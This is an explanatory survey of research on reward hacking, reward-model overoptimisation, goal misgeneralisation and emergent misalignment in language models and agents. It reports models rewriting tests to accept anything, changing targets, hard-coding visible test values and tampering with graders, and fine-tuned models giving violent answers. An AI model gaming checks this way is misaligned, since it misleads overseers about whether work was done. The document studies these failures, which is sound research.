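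## Training experiments and audits with a flawed reward

The Illinois breeders could measure the oil in a kernel. Developers who want a chatbot to give good answers have no comparable measurement, so they train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual three training steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, people choose the one they prefer, and a reward model learns to give answers scores that fit those choices. The standard assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is A's score minus B's. Under this assumption, people choose A 73% of the time when its score is one point higher and 88% of the time when it is two points higher.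 Finally, developers train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as the reward.

Nobody reads most of the answers in that last step, so mistakes in the reward model can go unnoticed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to apologise persistently, and the training run collapsed.

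### How the gold score rises and falls

Measuring this effect properly would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

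They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both methods, they defined a distance d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 2.4.

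The gold score's gain over the original model fitted these formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

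With larger proxies, β fell smoothly, while α barely changed under reinforcement learning. The gold score therefore peaked higher, and the language model could move further before the score began to fall. In the invented example, halving β would double both the height of the peak and its distance. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

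Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the fall.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the gold standard was itself a model. They show how a small model's judgements differ from a larger one's, but not how the larger model's judgements differ from people's, or how people mistake what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

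Later work has found the same rise and fall with other measures of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge to study methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions that differed from the training questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

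Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much a larger set of comparisons can help in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model answers as random draws from a normal distribution, and comparisons help to find the best draw. In this model, the highest attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Developers with little data should therefore stop optimising early, and collecting more data brings steeply diminishing returns. In the simplest version, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

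They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold scores closely followed the predicted curve, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues also used a model as the gold standard and left tests with human preferences to future work.

### Do more capable systems exploit more?

Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, and that the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. They had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only two sizes, though, and they warn that a model capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy might not follow their curves.

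In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their networks. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those cases the fall was sudden, because above a certain size the agents switched to a different strategy.

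In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a motorway. The true goal is a short average journey time, but the reward is high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which slightly slowed those already on the motorway. Larger networks stopped the merging cars completely. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 travel at 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it stops and the others travel at 30, the average is about 28.6, so the reward is higher even though one car never arrives.

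A sudden change like this is hard to predict from smaller agents. Pan and colleagues also tested several automatic detectors that compared each agent with a trusted one, and every detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. The true reward fell even in some cases where it was positively correlated with the proxy. The correlation was positive in most of their cases, but not in the motorway example.

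Pan and colleagues built these rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. One of the five also depends on a debatable choice of goal. In the insulin task, the larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the true goal was to minimise the patient's costs.

Later tests differ on whether more capable models exploit flawed rewards more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that could also describe how the scoring might be exploited. Its measure of hacking was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents on long tasks. Nearly all of them passed the tests they could see, but the stronger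 ones did better on hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though never zero. Ordinary bugs can also cause such a gap, and weaker models presumably write more of them, so the result is better evidence about code quality than about exploitation.

The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about size from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It cites one comparison within a model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

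Part of the disagreement may arise because a more capable system is better both at finding exploits and at earning the reward honestly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested the second effect on models that had moved from hacking to honest solutions and might move back. On easier tasks, one model stopped going back to hacking, though a weaker one still did. The fewer correct solutions were allowed to count towards each training update, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

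### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which true reward can be measured exactly. A model must combine a few numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. It receives one file containing the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and another containing a test that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can change either.

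The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The researchers separately check whether the answer solves the original problem, but don't use the result in training. A model cheats if its test passes but its answer is wrong.

In one problem, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target is 57. A correct answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model failed to find it and changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Another rewrote the test to accept anything.

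Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic even though cheating would have earned the same reward. This is fairly good evidence that models don't always learn to exploit a loophole, at least when the models are small and the training runs are short.

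The results changed when the researchers fine-tuned those six models on example solutions before reinforcement learning. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Following common practice, the researchers kept every example that passed its test, including those that passed by cheating. These cheating examples made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200.

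The models hardly cheated right after this fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90%. In a final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. As a control, the researchers removed the cheating examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again. It hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems, so its earlier cheating depended on the few bad examples.

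The proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In another experiment, every training set had 2,000 examples, and between 5% and 20% of them showed cheating. After training, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time at every proportion, even at 5%, when only 100 examples showed cheating. The larger set had nearly twice as many cheating examples, but the model trained on it cheated less than 20% of the time.

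Cheating began at different points in the models' progress. In the two models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, cheating started when the true reward stopped rising. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning, the true reward fell as cheating spread, so cheating replaced a skill these models already had. The timing can't show that a plateau causes cheating, but it fits the experiments in *From Rebound to Remedy*, where cheating returned sooner when honestly earned rewards were made scarcer.

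The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with some tests visible and others hidden. They counted a solution as cheating only if it passed the visible tests and another AI model judged that it copied values from the tests or returned fixed answers. Failing the hidden tests wasn't enough, because the solution might just contain a bug.

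By this measure, cheating rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B reached 17%. The rates on harder problems from LeetCode were 10–14%. The models also cheated in a new way. One problem asked for the largest divisor of n smaller than n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so one model wrote a function that always returned 1. This suggests that the models had learned a general habit of writing code to pass the tests instead of solving the problem, rather than one trick. The judging model's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human annotators' labels, so the exact percentages are less certain than the increase.

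Two features of the set-up limit how far the results apply to other systems. The prompt told models that they would be rewarded only if the test passed and didn't forbid changing the test, so editing it was less clearly against instructions than it would be in most software work. The cheating was also obvious and took a single step, whereas larger models on long tasks might find exploits that are harder to notice.

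### How often the tests are wrong

When a test passes wrong work, training rewards a mistake or an exploit. When it fails correct work, training discourages a good solution and, judging by *From Rebound to Remedy*, could also make exploits more attractive because honest work is rewarded less often.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for tests that accept incorrect fixes in SWE-bench Verified. This dataset contains real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests for judging a proposed fix. Rajan took the first 50 tasks and dropped one whose official fix didn't pass in the audit's set-up. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each patch that passed and the official fix on the same range of inputs, and called a task hackable if any of these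 patches behaved differently from the official fix.

The first version of the audit, in June 2026, reported a rate of 28.6%. Rajan later lowered it to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks, after finding that the supposed exploits on three tasks were the official fix. The rate also depends heavily on the attacker, as results with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 show.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where a patch went wrong on a case in the bug report |
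| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the official fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the official fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is more reliable, because a patch that differs from the official fix only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. Some exploits were blatant, such as a patch that checked whether particular tests were running and applied the fix only then, much like Ofria's digital organisms. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so none of these rates applies to the whole benchmark.

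These results also concern deliberate attacks, and ordinary training may produce fewer wrong patches. Rajan therefore examined solutions that developers had selected for passing their tests and used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of 873 solutions that differed from the official fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged most of those differences harmless, but judged 6.9% of the 873 solutions to be wrong fixes. The rate was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. No person checked any of these verdicts.

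These rates are higher than the 1.2% that was enough to set off cheating in Countdown-Code, but the comparison is loose because all the bad examples there were cheats, while many of these wrong fixes seem to be honest but incomplete attempts. In the third set, for instance, seven of the nine wrong fixes solved only part of the problem or broke something else.

OpenAI has looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. According to Rajan, its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found such tests in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* explains that OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. This is a sensible way to find unfair tests, but it makes the percentage much higher than it would be in a random sample. Even if every other task in the benchmark were fair, about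 16% of its 500 tasks would still have tests that reject correct solutions.

In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were broken. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others because "broken" covers more than either kind of error. The benchmark's maintainers later spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan tried to hack 100 tasks from the repaired version and still succeeded on 23.

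Flawed tests are hard to repair, partly because a stricter test can reject correct solutions. When Rajan had an AI model write new tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of those that gave a clear result rejected the official fix. Some tests are much harder to exploit, however. In another benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, an AI agent instructed to find exploits failed to find any in the 61 scientific tasks it completed.

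Estimates of how much passing work is wrong in normal use vary widely. Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing solutions from leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark as wrong, or 0.9%, and describes this rate as a lower bound. A separate audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined. The two audits covered different models and attempts, and Rajan counted a solution as wrong only if it broke a stated requirement when run and several AI reviews agreed it was wrong.

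It is also unclear how much these errors harm training. Rajan cites one preregistered experiment that compared training with and without naturally occurring tests that pass wrong work. The models' scores on separate problems differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

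## Experiments on which goal a system learns from training

Even if developers fixed every faulty test, a system could still learn the wrong goal, because correct feedback can't distinguish between two goals that call for the same behaviour in every training case.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. It scores each flight by adding up weights for price, stops and night flying. Alice dislikes all three, so her true weights are −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant happens to learn weights of 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked expensive night flights.

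| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past choice: price 7, nonstop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| Past choice: price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: price 3, nonstop, day | **−3** | 3 |
| New choice: price 9, nonstop, night | −12 | **11** |

The best score in each choice is in bold, and the new choice is invented. Both sets of weights give the nonstop flight the best score in the past choice, because avoiding a stop outweighs everything else there. When both flights are nonstop, the assistant picks the one Alice would hate. More examples like the past choice wouldn't help, but a single choice between two nonstop day flights at different prices would show whether she likes spending money.

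### A formal definition

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the problem formally. Let U be the training objective and S the set of conditions in which the developers train. Training is ambiguous between U and another objective Ũ if, under every condition in S, the two have the same set of best policies. An agent misgeneralises its goal under new conditions if

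1. it acts optimally by U under every condition in S, and
2. under the new conditions it acts optimally by some other objective Ũ, but very badly by U.

The second condition rules out mere execution failures.

Friedl and colleagues then prove an impossibility result. If training is ambiguous between U and an objective that diverges sharply from it outside training, and the training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it might produce one that pursues the wrong objective outside training. This follows almost directly from the second assumption. Real training methods have inductive biases, so the theorem, like the counting argument, doesn't show how likely the failure is.

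They apply the result to honesty. Suppose an engineer trains a system to judge whether code is correct, and marks every training example accurately, but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. "Report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward in training, and the system may learn either. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn to predict them, only the second goal earns the maximum reward. This is a specification error, and every system that maximises its reward has to copy the engineer's mistakes.

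### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The program-generated levels vary a great deal, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

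The agent often picked up the coin anyway because the coin was in its path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible. Someone who looked only at the scores could easily have concluded that the agent was mediocre at collecting coins.

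Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them throughout the level, including in parts where no coin had appeared during training.

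People who doubt the counting argument cite the 2% result because the agents learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange rules also fit the randomised levels, such as going for the coin only in layouts that resemble those levels. The result can also be read as worrying. Without the randomised levels, agents learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct and the game was simple, and the remedy was easy only because the researchers knew what to vary.

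The 2% threshold does not hold in every environment. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a larger region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

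In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It picked the gem 89% of the time. Training was consistent with either goal, reaching yellow things or reaching lines, so this was a mistake only if the developers intended lines.

A system may also learn to pursue something that only helped it earn rewards in training. One agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned rewards for opening chests and each chest used up a key. Later, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such goals because they are simpler than the intended goal or come up more often, and they compare this with human evolution.

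Such an agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent has one component that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so the component that chooses actions had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

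### Bad guides and needless questions

Shah and colleagues found a more harmful case in an agent that others had trained. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed between episodes. During training it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information needed to notice the problem.

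To compare this with an ordinary failure of competence, they flipped the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that skilfully follows a bad guide can score far below one that does nothing, which usually scores about zero.

"Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah et al., 2022) includes a language-model example that involved no reward and no change to the model's weights. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, was given a prompt with ten example dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, although the prompt told it to answer once it knew every value. The rule "ask at least one question, then answer" fitted all ten examples as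 well as the intended rule did.

A learned goal can also lie between the intended one and the worst alternative. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid game where apples earned points and shields protected against monsters. Some agents trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, though they also collected some apples. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included monster-free periods, behaved almost exactly as intended.

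### Training where the agent does worst

In all these games, someone had to know which situations would distinguish the intended goal from other goals the system might learn. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied a training method that searches for such situations automatically.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop with this mouse. In general, when possible returns run from 0 to 1, ordinary training can settle on the wrong goal whenever the share of levels that distinguish it from the intended goal is no larger than the gap from the best possible average at which training may stop.

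The alternative is to minimise the worst regret, where regret is the gap between what the best possible policy would earn in a level and what the current policy earns. A second program, the adversary, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. The corner-seeking mouse has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of 1 when the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse misses it. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst regret within some margin of the minimum, the agent's average shortfall stays within that margin under any mix of the available levels.

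The experiments used three grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random, needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower percentages. The most advanced method, which edits levels as well as replaying them and is given the best possible score for each, was robust in all three games even at 0.001%.

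But developers rarely know the best possible score. A practical version estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved in that level. In a game with keys and chests, this estimate misdirected the adversary, because high scores were unlikely by chance in the levels with few chests. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

The adversary also can't replay a situation that never occurs, so with no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if its random edits could create some. Developers don't have to know the wrong goal in advance, but they need to be able to generate the situations that expose it and reward the agent correctly in them. This is a reasonable requirement in a maze game but much harder to meet for a general-purpose assistant.

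### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Language models learn a great deal before developers train them for any particular task, so a small amount of further training can have wide effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also behaved in toxic and problematic ways on unrelated prompts. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect didn't occur when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

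Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow lesson, writing insecure code when someone asks for code, and a broad one, acting against the user. The educational version probably had no effect because insecure code helps a user who wants it for teaching, so those examples don't fit the broad lesson.

The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) says that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

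In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack, or cheat, on coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes their result as strong and consistent, and notes that they used Anthropic's real production environments together with training on synthetic documents. Its own experiment used only reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways of cheating in unfamiliar environments, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. Earlier training on documents may therefore affect whether reward hacking leads to broad misalignment.

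*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training models on synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour would stop reward hacking from causing broader misalignment. The researchers made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so a model could earn rewards by exiting before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly. As a control, they trained other models on a version with these loopholes closed. They trained some models on about 56,000 of the synthetic documents before the programming problems. The documents did not protect these models against broader misalignment.

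### How far the effect replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication of the insecure-code experiment. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on either secure or insecure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening and shooting the person after training on insecure code. Another model scored every completion for alignment from 0 to 10.

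A model counted as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. This comparison matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both of two training runs with different random seeds. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three more models met it in one run.

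In most cases the misalignment appeared late. Schreiber and Goldstein identified the last saved version of each affected model that showed no significant misalignment. On average, these versions had already learned 93% of the coding task, so models in this experiment could learn most of the narrow task before broad misalignment was detected. But the lack of a significant difference is fairly weak evidence that a model is unaffected, especially with so few training runs.

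Other results fit the pattern for large models but not a simple size threshold. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure-code training reduced alignment in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 billion and 397 billion parameters. Other data can badly affect smaller models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson that found rates well below 1% in the open models it tested.

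The format of the training data explains part of this variation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The advice format produced more misalignment than the code format, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. Insecure code may therefore be a weak trigger in smaller models partly because it looks so unlike the questions researchers use to test them.

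Even superficial features can mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 training sets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour often misbehaved in very different ways. The standard tests can also mistake a loss of ability for misalignment, so an overall rate is weak evidence of what a model has learned to do.

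### Personas and distance

One explanation for the spread is that a model already contains many characters from its training text, and narrow training brings out a bad one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for patterns of internal activity that push a model towards misalignment when researchers strengthen them. The most effective pattern, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to change how the model represents its role as an assistant. On this account, bad behaviour spreads because training can strengthen an existing character more easily than it can build a special rule for code.

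Li and colleagues dispute this and offer a measure of similarity instead. Before fine-tuning, they averaged a model's internal activity over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 other prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, they scored how evil the model's answers to those prompts were. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score. The same models showed almost no such relationship before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise used a model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be.

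The correlation of −0.73 makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest, although they found the pattern in many layers. For three of the four training sets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a bad answer. Prompts close to the insecure code data weren't more open-ended, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

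Their evidence against a single persona is mixed but useful. When they prompted a model to act as an evil character, its answers showed no relationship with distance, unlike those of the fine-tuned models. Bad medical and financial advice caused similar internal changes, but insecure code caused quite different ones. Removing the change associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. This counts against the idea that the same internal change turns every model from good to evil. A looser version of the persona account is still possible, in which different training data bring out different characters, more strongly on prompts that look familiar.

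### Regular does not mean foreseen

The agents in these experiments learned to move right, go to a corner, follow a partner or ask a question first, which are all simple rules with an obvious connection to the training data. These results don't support the idea that training picks a goal more or less at random from those that fit the data. Intended behaviour often generalises in the same way. Chatbots trained to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages, though an English-only rule would also have fitted the data. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules to find a narrower solution to one fine-tuning task, and found no strong runs that fitted the data equally well while staying better aligned. Training on that task seems to favour the broad solution consistently, even though it is unwanted.

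But a pattern that researchers find after training may not help developers predict what a system will learn. "Yellow things" and "lines" are both simple goals, and developers can't tell from simplicity alone which one an agent will learn. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Li and colleagues can now predict which prompts will produce the worst answers, but they developed the method on training sets already known to cause the problem. The games may also make learned goals look simpler than they usually are, since researchers built most of them around one simple alternative to the intended goal.

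I think the regularities are real and useful wherever developers can vary the feature that matters. But many features stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing, which is a harder problem. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings wherever its user prefers. During the pandemic it would keep booking restaurants, and might even argue with its user about it. No training example would have looked wrong, because all of them came from before the pandemic.

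Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely the failure is. They suggest choosing features that were fixed in training, varying them at test time, and counting how many lead the system to pursue a different goal. This count would be better evidence about reliability than another striking example, provided the researchers didn't choose the features because they expected failures.

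## Measurements and incidents in current AI systems

Several groups have begun to measure how often AI systems exploit a flaw in a task. Most of them test agents, which are language models that work in a loop. The model issues a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. An agent can open files, run tests and alter the computer it works on, so it often has ways to earn a high score without doing the task.

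### Thirteen models on the same tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through log files and speeding up a program. Every task had an honest solution, but an agent could also take a shortcut by copying answers from a file meant for the grader, inventing the result of a step it had skipped, or tampering with the measurement of its own work. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A program classified each run from a log of the agent's commands. Thaman checked 50 runs that the program had flagged and 50 that it hadn't, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

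Each task also had a harder version with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of attempts that included an exploit.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
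| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose on the harder versions for all 13 models. A typical honest solution took 23 commands on those versions and 12 on the standard tasks, and Thaman concludes that agents turn to exploits when honest work becomes laborious relative to the shortcut. Rates also jumped when tasks formed a chain of five or more steps. The fifth step is the first where the grader uses hidden data, so the agent can't check its result before submitting it.

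*EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models have the same architecture and learned from the same text, but differ in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a useful system. V3's post-training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The gap between 0.6% and 13.9% is far too large to be chance, but it may not come from reinforcement learning alone, because R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the examples that taught V3 how an assistant behaves. Thaman therefore describes the comparison as observational.

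The samples are small, with each model attempting 40 task instances and 35 chains. The published confidence intervals fit about 275 scored attempts per model, which matches six steps per instance plus the chains. If so, DeepSeek-V3's 0.6% represents one or two exploits, and its true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.6%. Claude's 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. The paper also gives V3 separate rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for the four kinds of task. These rates can't come from simple counts, because a single exploit in roughly 69 attempts would already be 1.4%. The differences between the high and low groups are reliable, but the order within each group is not. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates don't describe the leading systems of late 2026.

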